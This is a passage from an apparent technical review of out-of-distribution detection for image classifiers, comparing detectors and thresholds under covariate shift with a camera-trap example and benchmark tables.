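The same researchers scored the detectors on a second task, failure detection. In this task an image counts as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly, so a good detector flags both images from new classes and images from known classes that the classifier mislabels. Researchers disagree about which of the two tasks a detector should perform.

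MSP was the best of the nine detectors in every comparison. With ImageNet-R as the known images, its AUROC was 76.1%, compared with 48.0% when the task was to find only new classes. ASH-B came second with 71.7%, while KNN reached 52.7% and ReAct 47.9%. Under new conditions, a low MSP is therefore a fairly good sign that a label is wrong, but a poor sign that the animal belongs to a new class.

On ordinary images, maximum logit was 0.7 points better than MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding failures. The two detectors ranked new-class images almost identically, and MSP ranked correctly labelled images slightly higher. Maximum logit's advantage came from giving higher scores to images from known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. Those higher scores raise AUROC for new classes but make wrong labels harder to catch.

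### Corrupting both sides

Lee and colleagues report the broadest results for a shift that affects both known and new classes. They applied each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest of five severities, to images from both groups. The results served as a comparison for DART, a detector that updates itself, but most of the detectors they compared it with are fixed.

The table shows average AUROC over five new-class datasets, first on ordinary images and then on corrupted ones. RegNetY and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The last column uses a smaller network, WideResNet, trained on CIFAR-100. MDS++ divides each feature vector by its length, then applies the Mahalanobis detector.

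| Detector | RegNetY, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.94% → 72.81% | 84.42% → 61.70% | 75.29% → 61.62% |
| Energy | 85.52% → 76.15% | 89.61% → 60.83% | 76.79% → 64.31% |
| SCALE | 87.02% → 78.06% | 91.59% → 71.20% | 77.53% → 66.83% |
| ODIN | 81.86% → 80.01% | 73.21% → 86.54% | 69.50% → 64.54% |
| GradNorm | 57.26% → 77.44% | 87.12% → 76.38% | 43.62% → 50.74% |
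| KNN | 75.87% → 37.77% | 88.06% → 58.80% | 81.16% → 65.35% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.57% → 26.25% | 89.03% → 22.16% | 69.98% → 59.21% |
| MDS++ | 90.48% → 61.96% | 92.85% → 75.88% | 75.52% → 63.34% |
| ViM | 87.60% → 30.28% | 87.61% → 21.04% | 75.61% → 62.86% |

On RegNetY, the best fixed detector for ordinary images was RMDS, which also stores class averages and a covariance. Its AUROC fell from 91.03% to 50.69%, about chance, while the scores that use no stored statistics stayed above 70%. Lee and colleagues conclude that information from the training data helps on ordinary images but can become misaligned with the images a system receives later.

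GradNorm's rise on RegNetY reflects a low starting point. On ordinary images, it was close to chance on RegNetY but good on ResNet-50. On corrupted images, its AUROC was nearly the same on both ImageNet networks, at 77.44% and 76.38%. On ResNet-50, with iNaturalist photographs as the new classes, ODIN's AUROC rose from 51.10% on ordinary images to 92.22% on corrupted ones. The researchers used one fixed size of pixel change, which may suit corrupted images better. Neither result means that corruption makes new classes easier to detect in general.

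### Why some rankings reversed

ViM's AUROC falls as low as 30.28%, so it must be scoring the corrupted known images as less familiar than the corrupted new ones. If its stored statistics had only become useless, its ranking would be random and its AUROC would be about 50%.

Feature vector length may be part of the reason. Energy and GradNorm still rank known images above new ones after corruption, so known images probably still activate the network more strongly. In ViM and the Mahalanobis score, a longer vector can also mean a larger distance from the training data. If corruption pushes both groups out of the region the training images occupied, the images with stronger activations can land further away and get lower scores.

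Comparing Mahalanobis with MDS++ supports this explanation. Dividing by length, as MDS++ does, raised AUROC on corrupted images from 26.25% to 61.96% on RegNetY, and from 22.16% to 75.88% on ResNet-50. But length can't be the whole explanation, since KNN also divides by it and still fell to 37.77% on RegNetY.

The reversal also depended on the new classes. On RegNetY, ViM's AUROC was 18.87% with corrupted iNaturalist photographs and 54.02% with ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet-1K. Reversing the sign of ViM's score to correct an AUROC as low as 18.87% would ruin the score for ordinary images, and an owner would need labelled photographs from the new site to know when to do it.

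### Why CIFAR-100 behaved differently

In the table above, the detectors with stored statistics lost roughly 11 to 16 points on CIFAR-100, about as much as MSP and energy, and none fell below 50%. Lee and colleagues didn't investigate why, but their experiments allow some guesses.

Their WideResNet was trained on images altered with AugMix, which teaches a classifier to give similar outputs for clean and distorted images. Corruption may therefore move its features less, and the stored statistics may stay more accurate. If so, old class averages are less of a risk when the supplier trained the classifier on varied images.

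AugMix is unlikely to be the only reason. The researchers also fine-tuned two vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and describe no AugMix training for them. KNN fell from 79.58% to 56.81% on one and from 88.51% to 64.91% on the other, and MDS++ ended at 66.25% and 69.80%. These losses are larger than on the WideResNet, but both detectors stayed above chance. ViM fell below chance on one of the transformers, from 66.26% to 45.76%.

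The length of the feature vector could also matter. WideResNet's has 128 entries, compared with 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 3,024 for RegNetY. A longer vector has more directions in which the training images hardly varied, and Mahalanobis and ViM are most sensitive to changes in those directions.

The corruptions may also have affected known and new-class images more evenly on CIFAR-100. All its images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the new-class images were shrunk to the same size. Larger photographs from different sources vary more in sharpness and detail, so the same blur can do more damage to some than to others. Unequal damage can severely hurt detection. Even DART's AUROC fell to 0.29% when known images had the highest corruption severity and new ones the lowest.

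These detectors avoided a reversal but still did not perform well. The best fixed detector on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CoRP, reached 68.40%. CoRP measures how poorly a new image's features can be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

### A score that uses only the order of activations

If changes in the size of activations cause part of the damage, a detector could ignore size altogether. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) does this. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it as follows:

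1. For each of a set of known-class images, sort the activations by size.
2. Average the sorted lists to get a reference profile, and store it.
3. For a new image, replace its largest activation with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second value, and so on.
4. Pass the result through the final layer and compute a score such as energy.

Suppose the stored profile is 5, 3, 1, 0, and a daytime image of a fox produces activations of 4, 3, 2, 1. RAS replaces them with 5, 3, 1, 0. If the activations halve at night to 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, their order stays the same, so RAS produces the same vector and the same score. Any change that preserves the order leaves the score unchanged. If infrared light instead swaps the second and third activations, the vector becomes 5, 1, 3, 0 and the score can change.

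A change of scale alone therefore can't make the stored profile outdated, as it can with ReAct's clipping level. However, RAS also discards any real difference in strength between the activations for a fox and a wolf.

On the standard ImageNet benchmark, which uses unshifted images for both known and new classes, RAS raised energy's average AUROC on ResNet-50 from 84.03% to 86.55%, compared with 90.42% for SCALE. It helped much more on networks whose final activations can be negative. On one version of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, RAS scored 84.86%, compared with 59.36% for energy and 65.22% for SCALE. RAS needs no tuning on example OOD images, and a small number of known-class images is enough to build a profile that improves on energy. Guglielmo and Masana also found that held-out images work as well as training images, so owners who never received the training data could build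 the profile from their own photographs.

### Detectors built on image-and-text models

CLIP and similar models match images to written class names. They were trained on a far wider range of images than a wildlife classifier, so they might work better in new conditions. A detector built on CLIP would replace the camera's source classifier or run alongside it.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine such detectors in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They first built a benchmark called ImageNet-X by dividing the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes into 500 known and 500 new classes, splitting groups of closely related classes between the two. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are new.

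ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, divided by the same class lists. The known and new classes therefore both contain ordinary and shifted images, in about equal numbers. All nine detectors did worse on it, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. MCM, which takes the highest probability over the class names much as MSP does, fell from 74.32% to 68.83%. The best detector, NegPrompt, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%.

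The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Noda and colleagues also report larger drops for detectors trained on a few example images, and suggest that this training makes them rely on how the examples look. The evidence for this is weak, because the average drop was 5.9 points with such training and 5.3 without, and a detector without it had the largest drop.

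These drops are smaller than those for ordinary classifiers, but they may understate how much the shift harms detection. About a quarter of the pairs in ImageNet-FS-X compare a shifted known image with an ordinary new one, and the shift makes detection harder. Another quarter compare an ordinary known image with a shifted new one, and the shift makes detection easier. These effects can partly cancel in the average.

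CLIP's performance dropped more in Lee and colleagues' tests, which corrupted every image. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, MCM fell from 96.39% to 81.43%. MSP on RegNetY fell by about as much but started lower, so CLIP still separated known classes from new ones better after corruption. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from broad training with DINOv2. A classifier built on its frozen features beat an ordinary one of the same architecture in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

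### Camera traps and satellite images

Noda and colleagues' third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses naturally occurring shifts. One half comes from iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs. The known classes are 91 species, and the new classes are 90 other animal labels and "empty", for photographs without an animal. The shift is a change of camera location. The other half uses satellite images of buildings and land use, and the shift is a change in the year of the image.

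Of these tests, this is the closest match to the wildlife camera, and the detectors mostly did poorly. On camera-trap photographs, AUROC ranged from 57.62% to 78.74%. On satellite images, all nine detectors scored between 51% and 57%. NegPrompt did best on the ImageNet versions but worst on the camera-trap photographs.

The benchmark's published scores pool photographs from familiar and new locations, so they can't be used to measure how much of this is due to the shift. There is no sign in the accuracy figures that the new locations were harder. CLIP without extra training labelled 7.63% of known animals correctly at the familiar locations and 14.68% at the new ones. The best detector with extra training scored 45.43% at the familiar locations and 43.10% at the new ones. Because CLIP without extra training was not trained on these photographs, neither set of locations counts as more familiar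 for it. The main difficulty may be that the models barely recognise the species.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows what happened to MSP, or to MCM as its counterpart for CLIP, in each of the ImageNet tests.

| Test | Known-class images | New-class images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD | ordinary and shifted | unshifted | 76.02% → 60.79% |
| ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R | shifted | unshifted | 79.8% → 48.0% |
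| Lee and colleagues, RegNetY | corrupted | corrupted | 86.94% → 72.81% |
| ImageNet-FS-X (MCM) | ordinary and shifted | ordinary and shifted | 74.32% → 68.83% |

The score fell below chance only in the test where all the known-class images were shifted and all the new-class images were unshifted. That result doesn't apply directly to a camera at night, where the wolf is in the dark too. But the tests also differ in their classifiers and new classes, so the table doesn't prove that a shared shift is easier to handle.

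ResNet-50 allows a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply an MSP AUROC of about 61% for shifted known images against unshifted far-OOD images. MSP scored 61.70% when Lee and colleagues corrupted both the known and the OOD images. They used only the highest severity, which may have offset any advantage from shifting both groups. Even so, a shift that affects both groups can remove most of MSP's ability to separate them.

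Detectors that rely on stored statistics can fail in ways a standard test doesn't reveal. With ResNet-50, ViM and Mahalanobis looked like reasonable choices on ordinary images, but they ranked most pairs backwards after corruption. MSP and energy got much worse in every design, but on the two ImageNet networks they never fell below 60% when the new and familiar classes had the same corruption. An owner with no labelled photographs from the new site therefore has some reason to prefer MSP, energy, or a distance score that divides each feature vector by its length, such as MDS++.

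### Limits of artificial corruptions

Most of the evidence on shared shifts comes from applying filters such as blur, noise and fog to existing images. These filters leave the scene, the animal's pose and the background unchanged. Moving a camera changes all three, and infrared changes which parts of an animal look bright. A classifier's features could respond quite differently to these changes than to filters.

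Lee and colleagues used the highest severity, so their main results are also a poor guide to mild shifts. In most of their tests, each batch contained only one corruption, so the detector never had to compare a fox in fog with a wolf in clear weather. A camera that runs day and night has to do this with a single threshold. In a separate ResNet-50 test that mixed all 15 corruptions in each batch, MSP scored 62.71% and GradNorm 77.45%, so mixing alone didn't destroy the ranking.

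Filters also apply the same nominal severity to known and new classes. Lee and colleagues argue that a large difference in severity is unlikely when both groups share the same surroundings. But at a camera trap, a species that stays far from the infrared lamp will appear darker and less sharp than one that walks up to it. If foxes are a known class and wolves are new, this darkness could make wolves easier to flag when they are the ones that stay away, or cause foxes to be mistaken for a new class when they do.

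The iWildCam photographs in Wilds-FS-X include 3,801 of known species and 4,353 of new classes at familiar locations, and 14,526 of known species and 28,265 of new classes at new locations. A partial test would be to calculate AUROC separately for the familiar and new locations, using one fixed classifier and detector. The difference would show how much worse the detector separates new classes from known species at new locations.

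## Whether a familiar class in unfamiliar conditions should be flagged

The camera's owners might want a detector to find new classes, wrong labels or changed recording conditions. These targets often conflict. The table shows whether a flag would be correct under each target for two night-time foxes, one that the classifier labels "fox" and one that it labels "deer".

| Photograph | New classes | Wrong labels | Changed conditions |
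|---|---|---|---|
| Fox at night, labelled "fox" | false alarm | false alarm | correct |
| Fox at night, labelled "deer" | false alarm | correct | correct |
| Wolf at night | correct | correct | correct |
| Wolf by day | correct | correct | false alarm |

A detector that flags both foxes makes two mistakes if it is meant to find new classes and none if it is meant to find changed conditions.

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, similarly distinguished irrelevant inputs, new classes and domain shift, where known classes look different. For domain shift, they mainly wanted to know whether the classifier was still accurate, rather than whether the images had changed. Their example is an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures get worse as it ages. Because the ageing affects every picture, a system can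 judge a batch together.

### The case for and against flagging shifted images

In their full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues count shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that this tests how well a system generalises as well as how well it detects new classes. In practice, flagging shifted images of known classes can waste work. If a classifier trained on daytime photographs still recognises foxes at night, a detector that flags them all makes the owners label photographs that the classifier had already labelled correctly.

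Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to measure detection and generalisation separately, and they want detectors to tell shifted images from ordinary ones. Medical training data are often scarce or private, so it may be hard to train a classifier that works on every scanner. Flagging scans from an unfamiliar scanner could then be more useful than trying to improve generalisation.

They also note that an unchanged label doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction. A classifier trained on X-rays may work on a low-contrast X-ray but will probably do much worse on a CT scan of the same disease. Their benchmark therefore counts CT scans as near-OOD for a classifier trained on MRI scans, even though the patients and diagnoses are the same.

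Wang and colleagues, who compared out-of-distribution detection with open-set recognition, would ideally like classifiers to cope with covariate shift. Because such shift usually lowers accuracy, they also want to detect it. In their example, a self-driving car that has learned to recognise cars by day needs one detector to flag a bicycle as a new class and another to flag night-time conditions.

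Much of this disagreement depends on how accurate the classifier is under the new conditions. Flagging every night-time fox is mostly wasted effort if the classifier labels 95% of them correctly, but if it labels only 40% correctly, most of the flags mark mistakes. It also matters how much harm a mistake does, and misclassifying a brain scan is usually more harmful than misclassifying a fox.

### Competence regions

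Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested whether post-hoc scores can identify the shifted images that a classifier still labels correctly. They call the set of accepted inputs the competence region, and coverage is the share of images from the new conditions that fall inside it. With a useful score, raising the threshold should increase accuracy inside the region but reduce coverage.

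They used six datasets, each divided into four to ten domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained classifiers on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out. This gave 32 tasks, which they combined with nine classifiers and nine scores to make 2,592 experiments. In the main comparison, the threshold accepted 95% of held-out images from the training domains.

The table gives median results for KNN and MSP. "Gain" is how much more accurate the classifier was on accepted images than on all images from the new domain, in percentage points. "Gap" compares accuracy on accepted images with accuracy on the training domains, and a negative number means accuracy was lower on the accepted images.

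| Dataset | Gain, KNN / MSP | Gap, KNN / MSP | Coverage, KNN / MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (objects in four styles) | 11 / 7 | 0 / −4 | 66% / 84% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 / 8 | −13 / −12 | 82% / 84% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 2 / 2 | −9 / −10 | 87% / 93% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 32 / 4 | −8 / −38 | 37% / 85% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 4 / 3 | −6 / −8 | 85% / 94% |
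| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 28% / 60% |

Both scores raised accuracy on every dataset, but on four of the six, accuracy on accepted images was still well below accuracy on the training domains. The results also varied a lot between tasks. On Terra Incognita, the 90% interval for KNN's gain ran from 12 to 51 points.

In the examples Müller and colleagues plot, accuracy fell steadily as they loosened the threshold to accept less familiar images. At strict thresholds, accuracy was even higher than on the training domains, but the classifier labelled only a small share of the images.

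The Mahalanobis detector and two others that model or reconstruct the training features were much less useful, with median gains of two points or less on PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and DomainNet. The choice of classifier mattered little. Six of the nine classifiers were trained with methods designed to cope with new domains, but none of those six was consistently and significantly more accurate inside the region than an ordinary classifier.

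Terra Incognita is the closest match to the wildlife camera. Its medians imply that accuracy was about 40 points lower at a new location. Suppose accuracy is 90% at the old locations and 50% at the new one. For 1,000 photographs of known animals, the median gains and coverage would give roughly these results:

| | KNN | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right label | 303 | 459 |
| Accepted, wrong label | 67 | 391 |
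| Flagged, right label | 197 | 41 |
| Flagged, wrong label | 433 | 109 |

KNN flags about four times as many wrong labels as MSP, but also about four times as many photographs overall. The share of flagged photographs with wrong labels is similar, at 69% for KNN and 73% for MSP. Much of KNN's larger gain may therefore come from where its threshold falls rather than from a better ranking. Müller and colleagues likewise found that ViM and maximum logit had similar trade-offs between accuracy and coverage, even though ViM flagged more images at the 95% threshold.

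They also tried to choose a threshold that would keep accuracy at its original level. On data from the training domains, they estimated the probability of a wrong label at each score. They accepted images whose estimated error was no higher than the classifier's average error on those domains. With ViM, accuracy on the accepted images usually reached the original level, but only a small share of images was accepted. Maximum logit accepted more images, but accuracy on them often fell below the original level, including on Terra Incognita.

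### Outlier-aware accuracy

A single measure can combine the accuracy of accepted labels with the usefulness of flags. Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy (OAA), which at a given threshold is

OAA = (accepted images with the right label + flagged shifted images with the wrong label) / all images

Flagging a night-time fox counts as a success only if the classifier mislabelled it, for example as "deer". In the Terra Incognita example, OAA is 73.6% for KNN and 56.8% for MSP. It would be 50% with no detector or with one that flagged everything.

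Flagging a shifted image instead of accepting it adds one success if the classifier's label was wrong and removes one if it was right. Flagging therefore raises OAA only if more than half of the flagged images have wrong labels. OAA gives an unnecessary check the same weight as an accepted mistake. That might be reasonable for a wildlife survey, but a hospital would probably want to give accepted mistakes more weight.

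Wang and colleagues averaged OAA over all thresholds and found almost no difference between scores. For a classifier trained in the ordinary way, the averages were 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. The average includes thresholds that nobody would use, so the camera's owners would learn more from OAA at the threshold they plan to use.

### Detecting a change in conditions

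When the goal is to detect changed conditions, AUROC measures how well a detector separates ordinary images of known classes from shifted ones. A detector that ignores recording conditions would score 50%, even though ignoring them is ideal for finding new classes.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a ResNet-50. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC in each study. GenImage contains AI-generated images of ImageNet classes.

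| Shifted images | Gabetni and colleagues, transformer | Mondal and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (small shift) | 53.62–58.55% | 41.40–58.77% |
| GenImage (small shift) | 50.39–60.54% | not tested |
| ImageNet-R (large shift) | 63.76–87.06% | 60.63–87.94% |
| ImageNet-C (large shift) | 50.07–79.65% | 46.70–88.04% |

The best detectors were fairly good at spotting paintings and corrupted images, but no detector did much better than chance on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected ImageNet images. Conditions may therefore have changed even when a detector flags nothing.

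Small shifts are hard partly because the two groups of images overlap. If half the images are shifted, the lowest error rate that any detector could reach is

½ · (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If TV were 0.1, even the best possible detector would be wrong 45% of the time.

DisCoPatch, a detector trained on both ordinary and shifted images, reached an AUROC of 90.60% on ImageNet-V2. The images therefore do differ in ways that the post-hoc scores miss, and overlap doesn't explain the results there. On ImageNet-R, DisCoPatch reached only 71.98%, less than many of the post-hoc detectors.

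Gabetni and colleagues propose a method, S-PUNA, that needs no labelled examples of the shift. It needs ordinary images and an unlabelled pool that contains some shifted ones, and it works as follows:

1. Compute features for all the images with a pretrained network. The main tests used a middle layer of a vision transformer.
2. Mark the pool images closest to the ordinary ones as ordinary, and the most distant as shifted.
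3. Repeatedly add the images that are clearly closer to one group than to the other.
4. Stop when the features of the shifted group start to vary in fewer directions, which suggests that ordinary images are getting in.
5. Train a small separate network to tell the two groups apart.

With ResNet-50 features, S-PUNA reached 84.64% on ImageNet-V2. With transformer features, its average over all four datasets was 98.20% when half the pool was shifted and 91.61% when 5% was. The camera's owners could use it without changing their classifier, but they would first need to collect photographs from the winter site.

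Averaging a weak score over many images can also make it more useful, as long as the shift affects most of them. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 58.5% on single images, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for ordinary and shifted images. If the images are independent, averaging scores in groups of 100 would raise the AUROC to about 98%. Camera-trap photographs are less independent, because one fox may trigger the camera ten times in a row. A change in the mix of species could also move the average and cause a false alarm.

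### Changed scanners and surgical smoke

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three kinds of medical image. The table shows how well five of them separated ordinary images from shifted ones. Among the shifted images, the tissue images came from different scanners, the brain images came from a different scanner or type of MRI scan, and the surgical images contained smoke.

| Detector | Tissue | Brain | Surgery |
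|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.19% | 100.00% | 65.05% |
| ViM | 59.73% | 98.82% | 72.39% |
| KNN | 57.97% | 98.78% | 34.05% |
| MSP | 53.37% | 36.95% | 32.04% |
| Energy | 54.46% | 33.86% | 31.99% |

MDSEns is the version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from several layers. On tissue images, no other detector exceeded 60.26%. MSP and energy fell well below 50% on the brain and surgical images, so they usually scored the shifted images as more familiar than the ordinary ones. A hospital that relied on either score to flag images from a new scanner could miss the change.

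MDSEns had a different weakness. It separated a new cell type almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution had also changed, but did much worse when only the cell type was new. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from detecting covariate shift. Its high overall ranking on their near-OOD tests is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect a new class recorded on the same scanner.

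MDSEns also came last of 21 detectors in tests by Mondal and colleagues, averaging 45.43% AUROC over eight kinds of covariate shift. They had tuned the detectors on images of new classes. The medical tuning images often also differed in how they were recorded, which may have helped MDSEns learn to rely on the layers that reveal such changes.

A network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so they can contain signs of a new scanner or a blurred lens that later layers lose. The surgical classifier had learned to recognise instruments, and smoke often appeared only in the background. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier's features therefore contained little information about the smoke.

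In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe activations using only a few features at a time, on several layers of an unchanged classifier. Their detector compares these features with the average for the predicted class. On a vision transformer, corrupted images were easier to detect in earlier layers, while the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R were easiest to detect in the last layer. Using several layers gave a higher AUROC on every dataset than using the last layer alone, but it requires training a separate autoencoder for each layer.

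### Choosing a detector for each target

To find new classes, the owners need a score that changes little between day and night. High AUROC on a test with new classes isn't enough to identify such a score if the images of those classes also came from a different camera, as the MDSEns results show.

MSP is a reasonable first choice for finding wrong labels because it was the best detector in the failure-detection tests on ImageNet-OOD. KNN and ViM become more attractive if new species are common. When Müller and colleagues replaced up to a quarter of their test sets with new classes, flagging unfamiliar images raised accuracy more as the share of new classes grew. The increase was largest for ViM and smaller for MSP and maximum logit.

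ViM's good results here are consistent with its poor results on corrupted images. A detector that flags most night-time photographs will catch many wrong labels if the classifier performs poorly on those photographs, even if the detector can't distinguish a fox from a wolf.

The owners should try detecting changed conditions with a detector that uses the classifier's earlier layers, averaging its score over many photographs. A change in the average is a reason to check the classifier's accuracy at the new site, but not to withhold every label. They could run a second detector alongside this one to decide which individual photographs to flag.

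The targets also need different test data. Only a test for new classes needs labelled photographs of wolves from the winter site. Identified photographs of known animals are enough to measure how well a detector finds wrong labels among those animals. An alarm for changed conditions is the easiest to test before any wolves appear, because the test needs no species labels, only a record of where and when the camera took each photograph.

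## Thresholds carried over from the source

Whichever target the camera's owners choose, a threshold set on daytime photographs can miss it at the winter site, even if the detector still ranks foxes above wolves. Some new conditions also make the ranking worse, and a new threshold can't correct that.

### A failure that AUROC doesn't show

Suppose that scores at the old site follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for known animals and −3 for animals from new species. The owners set the threshold at −1.645, which flags 5% of known animals and accepts 8.8% of animals from new species.

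The difference between a random known score and a random new score has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(3/√2) = 98.3%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Now suppose the winter site lowers every score by 1. The two groups are as far apart as before, so AUROC is still 98.3%. But the false rejection rate is now

Φ(−1.645 + 1) = Φ(−0.645) = 26%

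The table shows this case and two others, all with the old threshold.

| Change at the new site | AUROC | Known animals flagged | New species accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 98.3% | 26% | 0.9% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 98.3% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Only known animals' scores fall by 1 | 92.1% | 26% | 8.8% |

A rise in every score is the hardest change to notice because it looks like an improvement. The owners get fewer false alarms, but the detector accepts more than a third of the new species. MSP and energy scores rose in this way on the shifted brain images in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests.

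When every score moves by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores the original error rates. But when only the known animals' scores fall, they move closer to the new species' scores. Lowering the threshold to −2.645 brings false rejections back to 5%, but the detector then accepts 36% of new species.

FPR95 does not reflect the common shifts either. It is 8.8% in the first three rows and 36% in the last. Doubling every score would also leave AUROC unchanged but would raise the false rejection rate at the old threshold from 5% to 21%.

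### One threshold for many kinds of new class

Benchmarks often hide this problem by treating each pair of ID and OOD datasets as a separate task. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that the threshold can then differ between OOD datasets, whereas a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs.

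ODIN and SNGP were compared on CIFAR-10, each with a single threshold set to flag 5% of known-class images. SNGP requires a specially trained network.

| New-class images | ODIN, AUROC | ODIN, new images accepted | SNGP, AUROC | SNGP, new images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.11% | 4.3% | 97.38% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11.4% | 99.09% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90% | 50.9% | 99.06% | 5.0% |

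At this threshold, ODIN accepts half of the house numbers, even though its AUROC on them is nearly 90%. With a threshold chosen using CIFAR-100 images instead, it accepts only 17.0% of the house numbers but flags 19.6% of the known-class images. The known classes are the same throughout, so controlling false rejections doesn't control how many new-class images the detector accepts.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also differ in how precisely the owners have to set the threshold. Suppose one detector gives every known animal 0.51 and every wolf 0.49, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an AUROC of 100% and make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.5. If every score falls by 0.05 and the threshold stays the same, the first detector flags every known animal, while the second still makes no mistakes.

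Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that rewards the wider gap, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot both error rates against the threshold, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, and average the areas under the two curves. A lower AUTC is better. They acknowledge the drawback that rescaling the scores can change AUTC even when the ranking stays the same. The owners also can't use it to predict how far a new site will move the scores, which matters as much as the width of the gap.

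### False alarms after harmless image changes

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how far a threshold can drift. Their detector detects adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the classifier, but it uses a threshold as an OOD detector does. They set the threshold on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, aiming for 5% false alarms. They then made five harmless changes to other images and tested the detector on them, first with the old threshold and then with a new one set on images with the same change.

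| Change | False alarms, old threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The old threshold worked for mild changes in brightness and contrast but failed badly on noisy and pixelated images. With new thresholds, the false alarm rate returned to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

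This shows that the new thresholds worked as intended, but not that the detector was still useful. Even a detector that assigned random scores would return to 5%, because the method sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless images fall below it. In the normal example, a false rejection rate of 78.78% means that known animals' scores have fallen by about 2.4. If new species' scores hadn't moved, a threshold that restored the 5% rate would accept about 86% of them. The owners therefore need to check whether known animals still tend to score higher than new species, as well as the false rejection rate.

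### Confidence in a new city

A probability threshold can fail in the same way as a score threshold. *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) trained networks to mark shadows in aerial photographs of two US cities and tested them on a third. The paper studied wrong labels rather than new classes.

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number so that its probabilities better match its accuracy. When this number was chosen using labelled images from the training cities, the average benefit in the new city was indistinguishable from zero over 63 combinations of network, training method and test city. The correction made the results worse in 26 of these combinations.

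One likely reason is that the shift affected some pixels more than others. The logits of correctly marked shadow pixels fell by 0.85 on average, while those of pixels wrongly marked as shadow fell by 0.15. Dividing every logit by the same number can't undo an uneven drop. With only two classes, it also doesn't change how the pixels rank by shadow probability.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that the ranking by confidence remained useful after the move, even where the probabilities became misleading. In 59 of the 63 cases, they found a threshold at which the error rate on the remaining shadow pixels was at most half a percentage point above that of a network trained in the test city. This typically meant discarding 25% of the shadow pixels, or 40% in Phoenix. They used labels from the test city to find these thresholds, so the result does not show that someone without labels could find them.

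### Rankings that transfer better than thresholds

In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of transfer separately. Eight language models extracted biomedical terms, such as gene and disease names, from documents, and a trained scorer estimated whether each term was correct under the dataset's rules. The researchers trained the scorer on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. They chose a threshold at which 95% of accepted terms should be correct (95% precision).

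The ranking transferred fairly well, with an average AUROC of 85.1% on the unfamiliar dataset, compared with 79.1% for counting how many models had picked out a name. The threshold was less reliable. The table shows the results with the old threshold and with one chosen on 100 labelled documents from the new dataset. "Recall" is the share of correct names accepted.

| New dataset | AUROC | Precision, old → new threshold | Recall, old → new threshold |
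|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 78.1% | 100% → 86.2% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| NCBI Disease | 91.0% | 97.9% → 89.0% | 10.0% → 73.7% |
| BC2GM | 85.7% | 77.1% → 54.4% | 41.5% → 1.9% |
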